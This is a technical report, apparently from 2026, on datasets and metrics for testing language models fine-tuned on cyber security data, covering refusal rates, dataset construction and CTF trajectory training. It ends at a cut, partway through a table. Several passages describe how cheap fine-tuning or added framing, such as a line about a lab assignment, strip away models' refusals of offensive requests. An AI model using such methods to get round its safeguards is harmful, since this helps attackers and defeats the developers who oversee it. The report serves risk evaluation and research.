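# Cyber Security Datasets and Metrics for Testing Fine-Tuned Language Models

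## What changes when a model is fine-tuned on cyber security data

A language model acquires most of its knowledge in pre-training, a long and costly stage in which developers train it on billions or trillions of examples of text, code and other content. Fine-tuning is further training on a much smaller set of data chosen for a specific purpose. For cyber security, that data might be vulnerability reports, descriptions of attacks, or records of people and programs working through hacking exercises. In this report, the starting model is the model before fine-tuning, the fine-tuned model is the result, and the adaptation data is the data used to fine-tune it. Most starting models have already learned to follow instructions and to decline some requests, including some for help with attacks on computer systems.

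Defenders and attackers need much of the same knowledge, so training a model on security data may make it better at attacking systems, more likely to comply with requests for attacks, or both.

### How the training works

In supervised fine-tuning, the trainer supplies prompts paired with the answers the model should give. The algorithm compares the model's predictions with each answer piece by piece and adjusts the weights (the numbers that set the strength of each connection in the network) to make that answer more probable. The answers may come from human experts or from a stronger model. Training on a stronger model's answers is called distillation. Small datasets can be enough. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes researchers who fine-tuned highly capable models on as few as 1,000 distilled examples.

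Reinforcement learning trains a model on scores for its own attempts, so it doesn't need example answers. Training makes the behavior that led to high scores more likely. The scores can come from people's preferences (human feedback) or from software that checks the result (verifiable rewards), as in mathematics or programming. Hacking exercises suit verifiable rewards because a program can check whether an attempt reached its goal. Rewarding solved exercises affects the model's skill, while rewarding human approval affects its manner and therefore which requests it declines.

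Either method can adjust all of the model's weights or only a small add-on called an adapter. The common kind, low-rank adaptation (LoRA), freezes the original weights and learns a small correction to some of the large matrices, or grids of numbers, that hold them. If a matrix M has 8,192 rows and 8,192 columns, the fine-tuned model uses M + BA in its place, where B has 8,192 rows but only, say, 16 columns, and A has 16 rows and 8,192 columns. Training then adjusts about 262,000 numbers instead of 67 million, or about 0.4% as many. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) cites an earlier experiment in which Lermen and colleagues used LoRA to undo the safety training of Llama 2-Chat 70B, a Meta model with 70 billion weights, for under $200 of computing. The low cost of undoing refusals is little evidence of what it would cost to teach a model to hack better.

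### Capability and willingness

Capability is what a model can do on cyber tasks when it attempts them. Willingness is how readily it helps with offensive requests that it should refuse, and it is usually measured by the refusal rate, the share of a stated set of requests that the model declines.

Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI (2024) reported an early case in which fine-tuning made a model more willing to answer harmful requests without giving it new skills. Researchers fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten examples through the company's public fine-tuning service, for less than $0.20. The model then answered a wide range of harmful requests, including requests to write malware. Ten examples teach almost nothing about malware, so that ability must have come from earlier training. The researchers also found that common, harmless datasets weakened refusals to some extent, so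 a customer can cause the change by accident. OpenAI later found a similar pattern in its open-weight model gpt-oss. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) brought the model's refusals of unsafe prompts close to 0%, while its scores on a general science test held up.

Changing the training data alone can change a model's capability. The Chinese developer Moonshot AI removed cyber material and vulnerability-research tasks from two training phases of its Kimi K3.1 Pro but kept general coding, according to The News International's *Moonshot AI restricts open-weight hacking ability in new Kimi model*. This is the reverse of fine-tuning on cyber data. A test version trained without these removals scored 90.5% on finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities in a controlled environment, and the released model scored 81.0%. Removing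 data does not teach a model to refuse, so the 9.5-point drop is most likely lost skill. However, the scores come from Moonshot itself, and the newspaper gives no refusal rates for the two versions.

How often a model complies with requests and how often it succeeds when it complies can move in opposite directions from one generation to the next. *CyberDualEval* (Saebo, Piccoli and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark, a standard set of test tasks, built from 430 known vulnerabilities. For each one, a model has to find and explain the flaw, then demonstrate it, then exploit it. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 complied with only 37.6% of the requests that the benchmark counts as safe, the lowest share among ten models. When it did comply, it succeeded 78.1% of the time, compared with 60.3% for the older Opus 4.8.

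Most of the refusals in that study came from the providers' systems rather than the models themselves. Among the seven closed models, whose weights the developers keep private, content filters and automatic switches to another model accounted for 5,586 of 5,614 refusals. Fine-tuning changes a model's weights but not these filters. A commercial product's low willingness score may therefore be very weak evidence of how its model would behave without the filters.

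### Exercises, ranges, scaffolds and judges

A capture-the-flag challenge (CTF) is a security exercise in which the solver must recover a hidden string, the flag, from a deliberately vulnerable program, file or website. The challenges cover fields such as cryptography, web applications and reverse engineering (working out what a program does from its compiled form). Scoring needs hardly any judgement because the string either matches or it doesn't. A cyber range is an emulated network, larger than a CTF challenge, in which an attack takes many linked steps. A model may be good at each step and still fail to get from one to the next.

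A language model only produces text. To attempt a CTF, it needs a scaffold, which is software that runs the model's commands, returns their output, keeps notes, and repeats the cycle until the model submits an answer or exhausts its budget. One complete attempt is called a rollout. The scaffold affects the score. Bengio and colleagues note that outside groups have reportedly used scaffolding to bring out greater cyber capabilities than pre-release tests had measured.

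Some outputs cannot be scored by matching a flag. A reply to an offensive request may refuse, give a warning and then a partial answer, or help fully. Evaluators often classify these replies with a judge model, a second language model given written grading instructions. Judge models are cheap to run but make mistakes, and changing the judge can change the measured refusal rate even when the tested model stays the same. Saebo and colleagues instead use a mechanical check for many of their hands-on tasks. They plant a random secret in a vulnerable copy of the target and in a repaired one, and give credit only if the model's script extracts the secret from the vulnerable copy and fails on the repaired copy.

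### The two differences to measure

Let C be a model's success rate on a fixed set of cyber tasks when it tries, and let W be the share of offensive requests it should refuse but helps with, that is, one minus the refusal rate on those requests. The effect of fine-tuning is then a pair of numbers:

Change in capability = C(fine-tuned model) − C(starting model)

Change in willingness = W(fine-tuned model) − W(starting model)

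If a test counts refusals as failures, fine-tuning can raise a model's score without making it more capable. Suppose a model refuses 40 of 100 offensive tasks and solves half of the other 60, for a score of 30%. If fine-tuning only removes the refusals, and the refused tasks were no harder than the rest, the model now solves 50 tasks and its score rises to 50%. Dividing successes by attempts only partly corrects for this, because the refused tasks may be harder. It is safer to compare the two models on tasks that both attempted. OpenAI makes a similar comparison for GPT-6 Cyber, its specialist security model. According to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* (2026), the company claims that the model beats the general-purpose GPT-6 Astra on most cyber tasks "even when Astra does not refuse the request".

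Both differences are also valid only if the two tests use the same tasks, wording, scaffold, budget, number of attempts and judge. Wording alone can have a much larger effect than training. When Saebo and colleagues added a line saying that the user was working on a lab assignment, the share of risky requests that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra correctly refused fell from 54.5% to 20.8% on a subset of 50 tasks. A study that changed its wording between tests could report a large drop in refusals that training did not cause.

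Scores on knowledge tests can also differ between publications. Foundation-Sec-8B-Instruct is a security model built on Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. *Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-8B-Instruct Technical Report* (2025) reports a score of 60.2% for it on MMLU, a test of broad knowledge in 57 subjects. *Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-Reasoning-8B Technical Report* (2026), which introduces a successor trained with reinforcement learning, reports 66.0% for a model of the same name. This 5.8-point gap is nearly four times the 1.5-point difference between the successor (68.3%) and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct (69.8%). A before-and-after comparison using scores from two publications would therefore be nearly useless here.

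The three open-weight models in *CyberDualEval*, whose weights anyone can download, refused five, ten and none of 1,290 requests. If one of them is fine-tuned, its willingness to answer those requests can increase only slightly, whatever the fine-tuning data contain. A change near zero would therefore not be evidence that the data were harmless.

### Who needs the answer

A company that offers fine-tuning as a service keeps the weights on its own machines, so it can inspect the data customers upload and test the models they get to use. At Microsoft, a training job fails if the data contain harmful content above a set severity, and the company evaluates the finished model for harmful responses before the customer can deploy it. According to OpenAI's *Safety checks*, the company also runs such checks on all fine-tuned models. Screening the data is not enough, because harmless datasets also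 weaken refusals. Above all, the company needs to measure how fine-tuning changes a model's willingness to comply with harmful requests, at a cost low enough to do so for every customer.

A security team building a specialist model chooses the starting model and the adaptation data, and wants to improve capability. It also wants a low false refusal rate, which is the share of legitimate security requests that the model declines. This is a good reason to build its own model, since five of the seven closed commercial models that Saebo and colleagues tested refused between 28% and 62% of safe requests. The team will also want to keep general ability. Foundation-Sec-8B-Instruct, for example, stays within 3 percentage points of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct in mathematics and coding. The team is most likely to skip measuring how willing the model is to help with real attacks, because its daily work does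 not depend on that.

A developer controls an open-weight model only until its release. Before then, it can filter the training data, as Moonshot did, or delay the release for more tests. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that after release, users can switch off any external filter, retrain the model as they like and share copies that nobody can recall.

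### Why the released version is the wrong thing to test alone

Developers of open-weight models have usually estimated misuse by counting how often the released model refuses unsafe prompts. Wallace and colleagues, who trained gpt-oss for harmful use before OpenAI released it, call this a key flaw, because a determined attacker will not use the model as released. In the terms above, such a count measures only W for the starting model. It does not measure C or either of the differences.

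Refusals are less durable than limits on capability. According to Casper and colleagues, dozens of steps of hostile fine-tuning have consistently undone state-of-the-art safety training, and the best defences that outside teams have checked last for several hundred steps. A low W at release is therefore weak evidence that W will stay low after fine-tuning. The effect on capability is harder to predict. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 81.0%, but the same project reached 90.5% with the cyber material left in, so fine-tuning on good security data might recover part of the difference, though how much is uncertain. Filtering whole scientific domains out of pre-training data seems to give lasting protection in some biology experiments, but Casper and colleagues consider the question unresolved for hacking, because its offensive and defensive skills are so closely intertwined.

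Nobody can test every modification, so a test on a modified model gives only a lower bound on what a better-funded or more skilled team could achieve. That lower bound is still more useful than a refusal rate that an afternoon of training may erase. Even so, Casper and colleagues found no such tests in the technical reports of most leading open-weight models, and gpt-oss was the only one they knew of whose developer had reported hostile fine-tuning before release.

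### Why the question is pressing in 2026

Open-weight models have become good enough at attacks for further training to matter. The security firm Irregular tested GLM-5.3, from the Chinese developer Z.AI, on 13 simulated multi-stage attacks. The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* reports that the model completed three of them at least once and refused none of the offensive tasks. The US standards institute NIST puts it only about four months behind leading American systems. In October, a run of critical vulnerability disclosures became known as "Black October". Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, describes it as the moment the cyber risks of AI models began to materialise, though he also sees the strain on incident responders as a sign that the system is working.

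New specialist models are being released under tight control. *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm* (Shao, 2026) reports that OpenAI launched GPT-6 Cyber on 5 November for a small number of approved customers. Defenders outside such programmes have reasons to use open-weight models. When OpenAI's agents broke into the model-hosting company Hugging Face in July, leading commercial models refused to help with critical defensive work, and Hugging Face switched to open-weight models that it ran itself.

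## Building text and instruction datasets for cyber security

To adapt a model to security work, dataset builders draw on the large amount of text that security specialists already write for colleagues, including advisories, incident reports, detection rules and solutions to exercises. They turn this material into either a text corpus or an instruction dataset. A text corpus is a collection of plain documents. Training on it is called continued pre-training because the model learns to predict each next word, as it did in pre-training. An instruction dataset contains pairs of requests and responses for supervised fine-tuning.

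*PRIMUS* (Yu, Chiang and colleagues, 2025) gives a common reason for using both text and instruction datasets. Models seem to acquire knowledge mainly in pre-training, and teaching them new facts through instruction pairs can make them invent things. The pairs probably matter more for a model's willingness to answer questions about attacks, because each pair that answers such a question also shows the model that these questions get answers.

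CyberLLMInstruct, a public dataset from the University of Kent, illustrates the whole process of building an instruction dataset. It contains 54,928 instruction and response pairs on subjects such as malware analysis, phishing simulations and zero-day vulnerabilities (flaws for which no fix exists yet) (ElZemity, Arief and Li, 2025). Building it took eight stages, from collecting sources to packaging the finished file. Models trained on it did well on a knowledge test but badly on safety tests, so its construction matters for both the knowledge and safety differences that fine-tuning studies measure.

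### What pseudo-malicious data leaves out

A follow-up paper, *Analysing Safety Risks in LLMs Fine-Tuned with Pseudo-Malicious Cyber Security Data* (ElZemity, Arief and Li, 2025), defines the pseudo-malicious data in CyberLLMInstruct. The data describes malicious actions and gives instructions for them in step-by-step prose and pseudo-code (an outline of a program in near-ordinary language), but contains no actual harmful code. The aim is to let researchers study the effects of harmful training material without distributing working tools.

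Leaving code out of a dataset protects against misuse better for some subjects than for others. Someone with only an outline of a malicious program must still write and debug it, although current models can do much of that work. About a quarter of CyberLLMInstruct concerns phishing and social engineering (tricking people rather than machines). A phishing message has no code to leave out, so describing an attack can come close to supplying one. Leaving out code also does little to preserve a model's refusals, since a model can learn to comply with attack requests from prose alone.

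### Choosing and filtering the sources

CyberLLMInstruct draws on capture-the-flag (CTF) challenges, academic papers, industry reports and databases of entries from Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), the public list of known software flaws. A CVE record is short and factual, a threat report describes what real attackers did, and a CTF solution works towards a goal. A dataset built from whatever is easiest to download will consist mostly of vulnerability records.

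Primus is a set of open datasets from the security company Trend Micro. Its hand-picked core, Primus-Seed, has 674,848 documents and about 191 million tokens (words or pieces of words). Vulnerability records make up 83% of the documents but only 51% of the tokens, because they average 175 tokens each, while items from security blogs and news sites average 3,310. Another 34% of the tokens come from the websites of security companies, which Yu and colleagues say may include product descriptions and company profiles. The core also has better material than a web crawl could supply, because Trend Micro's threat experts contributed intelligence from public advisories, underground forums and honeypots, which are decoy systems that record attacks.

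Builders have long used simple rules to select sources. *CySecBERT* (2022) describes a model trained partly on 38 blogs, which yielded just over 151,000 posts after duplicates and posts under 300 characters were removed. In *Ignore Me But Don't Replace Me* (2024), the researchers selected websites by audience, keeping 30 of 60 because those more often published technical detail. *VectraYX-Nano* (2026) describes a corpus of about 170 million tokens for a Spanish-language model, whose builders had to translate much of the material on malware and exploits.

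Filtering then removes bad text from good sources. Yu and colleagues scored documents by perplexity, a measure of how poorly a language model predicts a text, using a small model built from English Wikipedia. They set a cut-off for each source by hand and discarded the documents above it. This could discard useful security text, which is full of commands, file paths and other strings that any model of Wikipedia would predict poorly. Inspecting each source by hand reduces this risk. Yu and colleagues also borrowed a set of web-cleaning rules but dropped the one that rejects any page with a curly bracket, because it would have removed a lot of code.

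To find more text, they trained a small classifier to distinguish their core documents from random web pages and ran it over FineWeb, a cleaned archive of the web. They drew 50 pages from each band of scores and asked OpenAI's GPT-4o whether each page was about security. Below a score of 0.003, fewer than half of the pages were about security, so they kept only the pages above that score, which contained 15.3 billion tokens. Low-scoring pages far outnumber high-scoring ones, so much of this text is probably not about security.

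The corpus behind Foundation-Sec-8B, Cisco's security model, came from a similar process. Mayoral-Vilches (2026), in *Cybersecurity AI (CAI) Dataset*, puts it at about 5.1 billion tokens and lists the steps as a web crawl, a relevance filter, removal of near-duplicates and a quality filter. *Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-Base-8B Technical Report* (2025) gives the scarcity of specialised training data as one reason the field has been slow to adopt language models. A larger corpus isn't necessarily better, though. Mayoral-Vilches cites a model that outperformed larger specialised ones after training on 126 million words, roughly a twentieth of the data its competitors had used. However, that model started from Llama 3.3 with 70 billion weights, so its advantage may come more from the starting model than from the text.

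### Turning documents into pairs

Dataset builders can use fixed rules to turn structured sources into question-and-answer pairs. *CyberPal.AI* (Levi, Alluouche and colleagues, 2024) describes SecKnowledge, an IBM instruction dataset designed around the knowledge of security experts. The experts' schemas specify which fields of a record a program should read and how it should turn them into questions and answers. The program converts Sigma rules, which describe suspicious events in system logs, into explanations of how to detect an attack. For longer answers, it uses BRON, a graph that links catalogues of attacks, weaknesses and vulnerabilities. It turns a path through the graph, such as one from an attack technique to the weakness it exploits, into a written chain of reasoning.

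*Toward Cybersecurity-Expert Small Language Models* (2025) reports that this first step produced about 153,000 instructions. A language model then generated more from those seeds, and Mayoral-Vilches counts about 400,000 in the full dataset. If both figures are right, roughly 60% of SecKnowledge is synthetic text from the later step. Reviewers can trace answers in the rule-based part back to a public record, but this part is repetitive. *Toward Cybersecurity-Expert Small Language Models* acknowledges that the original templates can lead to thin explanations and short chains of reasoning. It presents an improved version, SecKnowledge 2.0, which adds step-by-step reasoning and ties answers more firmly to evidence.

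When a task has no record to copy the answer from, a stronger model can write it. Primus-Instruct has 496 security tasks, such as explaining an alert or repairing an unsafe cloud configuration, plus 339 general conversations. GPT-4o wrote the answers, and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, acting as judge, removed those that weren't helpful enough. The dataset is much smaller than CyberLLMInstruct because it is meant only to restore instruction-following after continued pre-training. A judge that grades helpfulness can still pass a fluent but wrong answer, so this check is weaker than comparing answers with a record.

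### What the eight categories can support

ElZemity and colleagues give each category's share of CyberLLMInstruct. Multiplying these shares by the dataset's 54,928 records gives approximate counts. The last column below gives the 95% margin of error for a model that answers half the test questions in a category correctly, if a random tenth of that category is set aside for testing.

| Category | Share | Records (approx.) | Margin on a 10% test sample |
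|---|---|---|---|
| Malware | 35% | 19,225 | ±2.2 points |
| Phishing and social engineering | 25% | 13,732 | ±2.6 points |
| Denial of service (overloading a system) | 10% | 5,493 | ±4.2 points |
| Man-in-the-middle (intercepting traffic) | 10% | 5,493 | ±4.2 points |
| Zero-day exploits | 8% | 4,394 | ±4.7 points |
| Password attacks | 6% | 3,296 | ±5.4 points |
| Internet of Things | 3% | 1,648 | ±7.6 points |
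| Injection attacks | 3% | 1,648 | ±7.6 points |

The published shares are rounded to whole percentages, so a 3% category could hold about 1,370 to 1,920 records. That is plenty to change how a model responds, since ten examples were once enough to weaken GPT-3.5 Turbo's refusals. It may also be enough to teach a subject's vocabulary and the usual form of an answer.

About 1,650 records on injection are too few for fine distinctions. Comparing how much offensive and defensive records harm refusals, at three levels of difficulty and for each of five years, would split them into 30 groups with an average of 55 records each, and the rarer combinations may have none. A test on 165 held-back records could also miss a real change of several points. If many of the records come from the same few documents, the true uncertainty is larger than the table shows.

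Labelling mistakes also do the most damage in small categories. If 385 malware records were mislabelled as Internet of Things, the malware category would shrink by only 2%, but those records would make up nearly a fifth of the Internet of Things category. Such mistakes are easy to make because the categories overlap. "Internet of Things" names a target, "zero-day" describes how new a flaw is, and "injection" is a technique, so one attack could belong to all three. Allowing several labels per record would fix this.

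Each category's share of the dataset reflects how often those attacks occur, not how much harm they do. ElZemity and colleagues describe the mix as balanced and true to real-world threats, but also list category imbalance as a limitation. Frequency is a sensible guide for an assistant that helps with everyday incidents, but a poor one for a study of dangerous capability. If, for illustration, a zero-day attack typically did ten times the damage of any other kind, weighting the categories by damage would raise its share from 8% to 47%. A builder who publishes both weightings lets readers choose the one that fits their purpose.

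### Expert review and rewriting

A single author carried out the expert review of CyberLLMInstruct, on a sample of the records. The strength of this check depends on the sample size. If a reviewer reads 500 randomly chosen records and finds no errors, the true error rate is probably below 0.6%, but the full set could still contain about 330 bad records. The review would provide almost no assurance for the small categories. Only about 15 of those 500 records would be about injection attacks, and finding no errors in 15 records is compatible with an error rate of up to 18%. Sampling each category separately would solve this problem with little extra work.

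A larger sample wouldn't reveal whether another expert would make the same judgements. For that, two reviewers have to label some of the same records independently. Cohen's kappa is the usual measure of their agreement:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Two people who assigned categories at random in the proportions shown in the table would agree about 22% of the time. If real reviewers agreed on 80% of the records, κ would be about 0.74, which most researchers would accept. κ can't be calculated with only one reviewer, so nobody can tell whether the labels reflect clear categories or that reviewer's habits.

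Rewriting uneven sources with a model makes them readable and consistent, but it can also make them too consistent. When one or two models rewrite every record, the fine-tuned model learns their phrasing along with the security content, and it may cope less well with clumsily worded questions from real people. Yu and colleagues reduced this risk for Primus by picking one of four models at random for each rewrite and asking for different styles, including blog posts, textbook passages and questions with answers.

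Security data also limits which models can be used to prepare a dataset. For their follow-up, ElZemity and colleagues reworded every pair in CyberLLMInstruct to add warnings about misuse, statements about the law and an explanation of defensive uses. They tried GPT-4o, Claude 3 and Llama 3 70B, which either refused the material or were impractical to run at that scale. They chose DeepSeek-R1, partly because it had fewer safeguards. A dataset that commercial models refuse to process may therefore carry the style and mistakes of whichever model is most permissive.

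Fine-tuning on the reworded pairs gave much safer models than fine-tuning on the originals, so rewriting can change a model's willingness to comply with unsafe requests even when the technical subject stays the same. A builder can measure this effect by keeping an untouched copy of some records and fine-tuning the same starting model on each version. An expert can also compare the two versions to check whether the rewriting has changed a version number, a command or the order of steps. The Kent group checked its reworded pairs by hand for consistency and completeness, but this kind of check may catch missing warnings more reliably than subtle technical errors.

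### How to check diversity

The number of records in a dataset is a poor measure of its variety. A better measure is the effective number of categories, 1/Σp², where p is the share of each category. Eight equal categories would score 8. CyberLLMInstruct scores about 4.6, so it is about as varied as a dataset with four or five equal categories. The score also depends on whether the shares are calculated from documents or tokens. When Primus-Seed is categorized by source, it scores 1.4 using documents and 2.6 using tokens.

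Broad categories can hide large gaps, so a builder should also compare the data with a public taxonomy. The best known is ATT&CK, a catalogue from the US non-profit MITRE that sorts attackers' behaviour into tactics (their goals) and techniques (their ways of reaching them). The builder labels each record with techniques and reports the share of all techniques that have at least, say, 20 records. A minimum matters because a single record is little evidence that the data covers a technique. The equivalent for software flaws is the Common Weakness Enumeration, which has more than 900 categories.

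Coverage is easy to overrate, because one templated question per entry gives the same coverage as a hundred varied questions per entry. SecKnowledge will cover many entries in such catalogues because it draws on them directly. Automatic labelling is also unreliable. When Yu and colleagues asked OpenAI's o1-preview to extract ATT&CK techniques from 60 descriptions of attacks, they could accept only two of its answers as correct. Newer models are surely better at this, but a person still needs to check a sample of the labels behind a coverage figure.

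Near-duplicates inflate a dataset without adding much to it. Yu and colleagues looked for them with MinHash, which compares short fingerprints of documents instead of the full text. The program breaks each document into overlapping runs of five words and computes 112 fingerprints from them, in 14 groups of eight. Two documents count as duplicates if all eight fingerprints match in any group. Let s be the number of runs that the two documents share, divided by the number of different runs in both together. Each fingerprint then matches with probability s, so the chance of flagging the pair is:

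P = 1 − (1 − s⁸)¹⁴

For s = 0.5 this is about 5%, for s = 0.75 it is 77%, and for s = 0.9 it is over 99.9%.

Deduplication cut the FineWeb security pages from 15.3 billion tokens to 2.57 billion, so about 83% of the text was repetition. To test whether removing it helped, Yu and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct for two epochs on each of two samples: 0.23 billion tokens of high-scoring text from after deduplication, and the same amount from before it. The deduplicated text gave clearly better results on multiple-choice security questions. This is good evidence that deduplication helped, because both samples were the same size.

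Checking instruction pairs for duplicates requires more care. Two templated questions about different vulnerabilities may look like duplicates because they share most of their words, while MinHash will probably miss two rewrites of the same advisory that share very few. It is better to compare instructions and responses separately, and to add a method that compares meaning as well as words.

It is hard to tell from a dataset's list of subjects how much of it is offensive and how much is defensive. CyberLLMInstruct names its categories after attacks, but "malware" could include requests to analyse a malicious program as well as requests to make one, and the two probably have different effects on a model's willingness to comply. All five kinds of security task in Primus-Instruct are defensive. Mayoral-Vilches's collection, which comes from people using an AI hacking tool, leans heavily towards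 offence, with 36.4% of prompts matching offensive patterns and 4.4% matching defensive ones. Those figures are rough, because they come from simple rules and a prompt can match several categories. A builder should label each record's purpose separately from its subject and have people check a sample.

Quality control can easily remove the hardest examples from a dataset. To build Primus-Reasoning, Yu and colleagues gave o1-preview questions from CTI-Bench, a test of threat-intelligence skills, and kept its reasoning only where the final answer was correct. They kept 806 of 1,000 answers to multiple-choice questions, but only 231 of 1,000 on rating the severity of a vulnerability and 2 of 60 on ATT&CK. The filter made the data more accurate but removed most of the hardest material. Publishing the acceptance rate for each task, as Yu and colleagues do, at least shows readers what was lost.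 Dataset builders can also test the starting model on a sample of records to find those it already answers well, since training on these would improve it little.

Each record should also have a date, preferably the date of the vulnerability or incident rather than the download. Advice on software goes out of date quickly, and a corpus collected this year may mostly describe old flaws. Without dates, nobody can tell whether a model failed on recent vulnerabilities because it learned badly or because its training data included none.

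### Licences, personal data and release

Permission to read a document doesn't necessarily include permission to republish it as training data. Trend Micro released the Primus datasets under ODC-BY, a licence that allows reuse with attribution, and its models under the permissive MIT licence. ODC-BY covers rights in the database as a whole, but not any separate copyright in the documents. Primus-Seed includes pages from books and company websites, so a careful user still needs to know where each record came from. Source and licence fields for every record provide this information and let the builder remove one publisher's material without taking down the whole dataset.

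Copyright was also one reason ElZemity and colleagues rewrote their data on their own machines, where no outside company would see it. Working locally doesn't settle whether anyone may publish the pairs made from that material, since rewording a protected text doesn't necessarily free it from copyright.

Security sources contain personal data that an ordinary name filter would miss. Forum posts can expose usernames and victims' details, and honeypot records contain internet addresses. Text from working professionals is riskier. In the collection that Mayoral-Vilches describes, users routinely pasted live passwords, access tokens and the names of production machines into their prompts. He says they knew that the tool logged their input, but the clients whose systems those passwords open may not have known. Dataset builders can test redaction by planting fake credentials in the raw text beforehand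 and counting how many remain afterwards, because if any remain, real ones probably do too.

Trend Micro and the Kent group made their datasets public, while Mayoral-Vilches's company, Alias Robotics, gives access only to partner organisations and customers. Cisco released the Foundation-Sec model, so outsiders can test it, but they cannot count the duplicates or categories in its training text.

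The case for open release is strongest for public records and defensive tasks. Other researchers can find mistakes, repeat experiments and check whether test questions have slipped into the data, while an attacker gains little that a search engine wouldn't provide. The judgement is harder for offensive pairs. Withholding them will hardly protect a model's refusals, since anyone can write the few examples needed to weaken them. But it can keep attackers from gaining skills and secrets, such as detailed records of successful attacks on real targets. These records are hard to collect and can't be withdrawn once they are public.

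A dataset builder can publish the defensive part of the data, along with the processing code, category counts and diversity check results, and share the offensive part only with approved researchers under an agreement. CyberLLMInstruct would suit this arrangement if its records were labelled by purpose, because its public category names alone don't distinguish studying malware from making it.

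## Training data recorded from hands-on exercises

Security documents and question-and-answer pairs can teach a model what a technique is and how to explain it. To solve a hands-on exercise, the model must also run commands, using the output of each to choose the next. A question-and-answer pair doesn't show this process because it ends after one reply. *How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?* (Milner, Shao and colleagues, 2026) cites CAIBench, a collection of over 10,000 test items. CAIBench's creators found that models' security knowledge did not translate into an ability to attack or defend.

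### What a trajectory contains

A trajectory is the record of one attempt at a task. It starts with the task description, then alternates between the model's actions (usually some reasoning and a command) and its observations, which are the computer's output. Supervised fine-tuning on a trajectory with actions a₁ to a_T and observations o₁ to o_T increases this sum:

Σ log P(aₜ | task, a₁, o₁, …, aₜ₋₁, oₜ₋₁)

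Each action is therefore an example of what to do given everything that has happened so far, including any failed commands. Recovering from failure matters more as tasks get longer. If a model chooses a workable step 95% of the time but cannot recover from a bad one, it will finish 60% of 10-step exercises and 13% of 40-step ones.

### CTF-Dojo: attempts at running challenges

Until recently, few records of hands-on exercises were available for training open-weight models. To collect some, *Training Language Model Agents to Find Vulnerabilities with CTF-DOJO* (Zhuo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) assembled 658 CTF challenges from 50 competitions held between 2011 and 2025. The challenges come from an archive run by pwn.college, a security teaching project at Arizona State University. Each one runs in a container, an isolated package holding a program and everything it needs. A language model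 wrote the configuration files, which can take an expert an hour per challenge. In all three separate builds, 650 of the 658 challenges started and responded correctly. This doesn't prove that they can be solved, and the researchers tested only a tenth of them by hand.

Two open-weight models, DeepSeek-V3-0324 and Qwen3-Coder, served as teachers. Each attempted every challenge six times, with a limit of 40 turns per attempt. About one attempt in eight succeeded, which gave 1,006 trajectories covering 274 challenges. The researchers kept at most two trajectories per challenge, so that easy challenges would not dominate, and dropped the longest trajectories. They then fine-tuned Qwen3 models with 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters on the remaining 486 trajectories.

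The models attempted each of 323 tasks once: 91 high-school-level tasks from InterCode-CTF, 192 university-level tasks from NYU CTF Bench and 40 professional-level tasks from Cybench. The overall score is the share of tasks solved.

The paper's main result is that the 32B model improved from 20.3% to 31.9%, a gain of 11.6 percentage points. The starting figure is probably too low because it relies on a score of 60.0% on InterCode-CTF. Another study by the same group reports 65.9% for the same model, or 60 of 91 tasks, so someone may have entered the number of solved tasks as a percentage. The paper's experiment on dataset size starts from 22.0%, which makes the gain 9.9 points.

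That gain means the model solved 103 tasks instead of 71. Half of the 32 additional tasks are in the easiest test set, where its total rose from 60 to 76. It solved 20 instead of 9 on NYU CTF Bench and 7 instead of 2 on Cybench. The score rose almost linearly as the researchers added trajectories, so using many more than 486 would probably have raised it further. In *Feyospace-v1*, Li, W and colleagues (2026) have since reported keeping 164,269 trajectories after execution checks and an audit of the evidence.

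### Which ingredients helped

Zhuo and colleagues also ran ablations, experiments that remove or change one ingredient to see what it contributes. In one, they found published solutions for 150 of the challenges, removed the flags, and gave the models the rest of each solution as a hint. The average number of challenges solved across six models rose from 168 to 217. Nearly all of the 49 extra solves must come from the 150 challenges with hints, so the hints made the difference in about a third of them.

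The researchers deleted the hints from the trajectories before training. This keeps the solutions out of the data, but the teacher can then appear to choose the right approach for no reason. A model trained on these trajectories might learn to guess in situations where the teacher had relied on a hint.

Another ablation varied the environment between attempts by changing details such as port numbers, file paths and flags. Over four attempts per challenge, DeepSeek-V3 solved 217 challenges, up from 156 without these changes, and Qwen3-Coder solved 211, up from 169. Zhuo and colleagues conclude that variety prevents overfitting, meaning reliance on accidental details of one environment. This explanation is doubtful because the teacher models were not learning between attempts. They also offer a simpler explanation, that some environments were misconfigured and rebuilding them with new settings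 sometimes made them work.

Both experiments measure how many challenges models solved during data collection, so they show that hints and variation produce more trajectories, but not that those trajectories train a better model.

The fine-tuned 32B model scored 29.4% after training on trajectories from one teacher, Qwen3-Coder, 31.3% after training on those from another, DeepSeek-V3, and 31.9% after training on both sets. The combined set beat DeepSeek-V3's alone by only two tasks and was also larger, so this is weak evidence that a variety of teachers helps. The teachers' successes overlapped heavily, with both solving the same 181 of the 274 challenges.

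### Cyber-Zero: simulated attempts

Many competitions shut down their servers soon after they end, but participants' written solutions stay online. *Cyber-Zero* (Zhuo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses 6,188 of these solutions, covering 4,610 challenges from 543 competitions, to generate simulated trajectories without running any challenge. One copy of DeepSeek-V3 acts as a competitor who sees only the challenge. A second copy, which also sees the written solution and the flag, simulates the computer's output and can give hints when the competitor gets stuck.

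The competitor is instructed to make mistakes on purpose so that the data includes recoveries. These deliberate mistakes may differ from the ones a model makes unintentionally.

After filtering, 9,464 trajectories remained. Zhuo and colleagues used them to fine-tune the same three Qwen3 models and ran the same tests as for CTF-Dojo. The table gives the number of tasks solved out of 323, calculated from the published percentages.

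| Starting model | Before fine-tuning | After CTF-Dojo (486 trajectories) | After Cyber-Zero (9,464 trajectories) |
|---|---|---|---|
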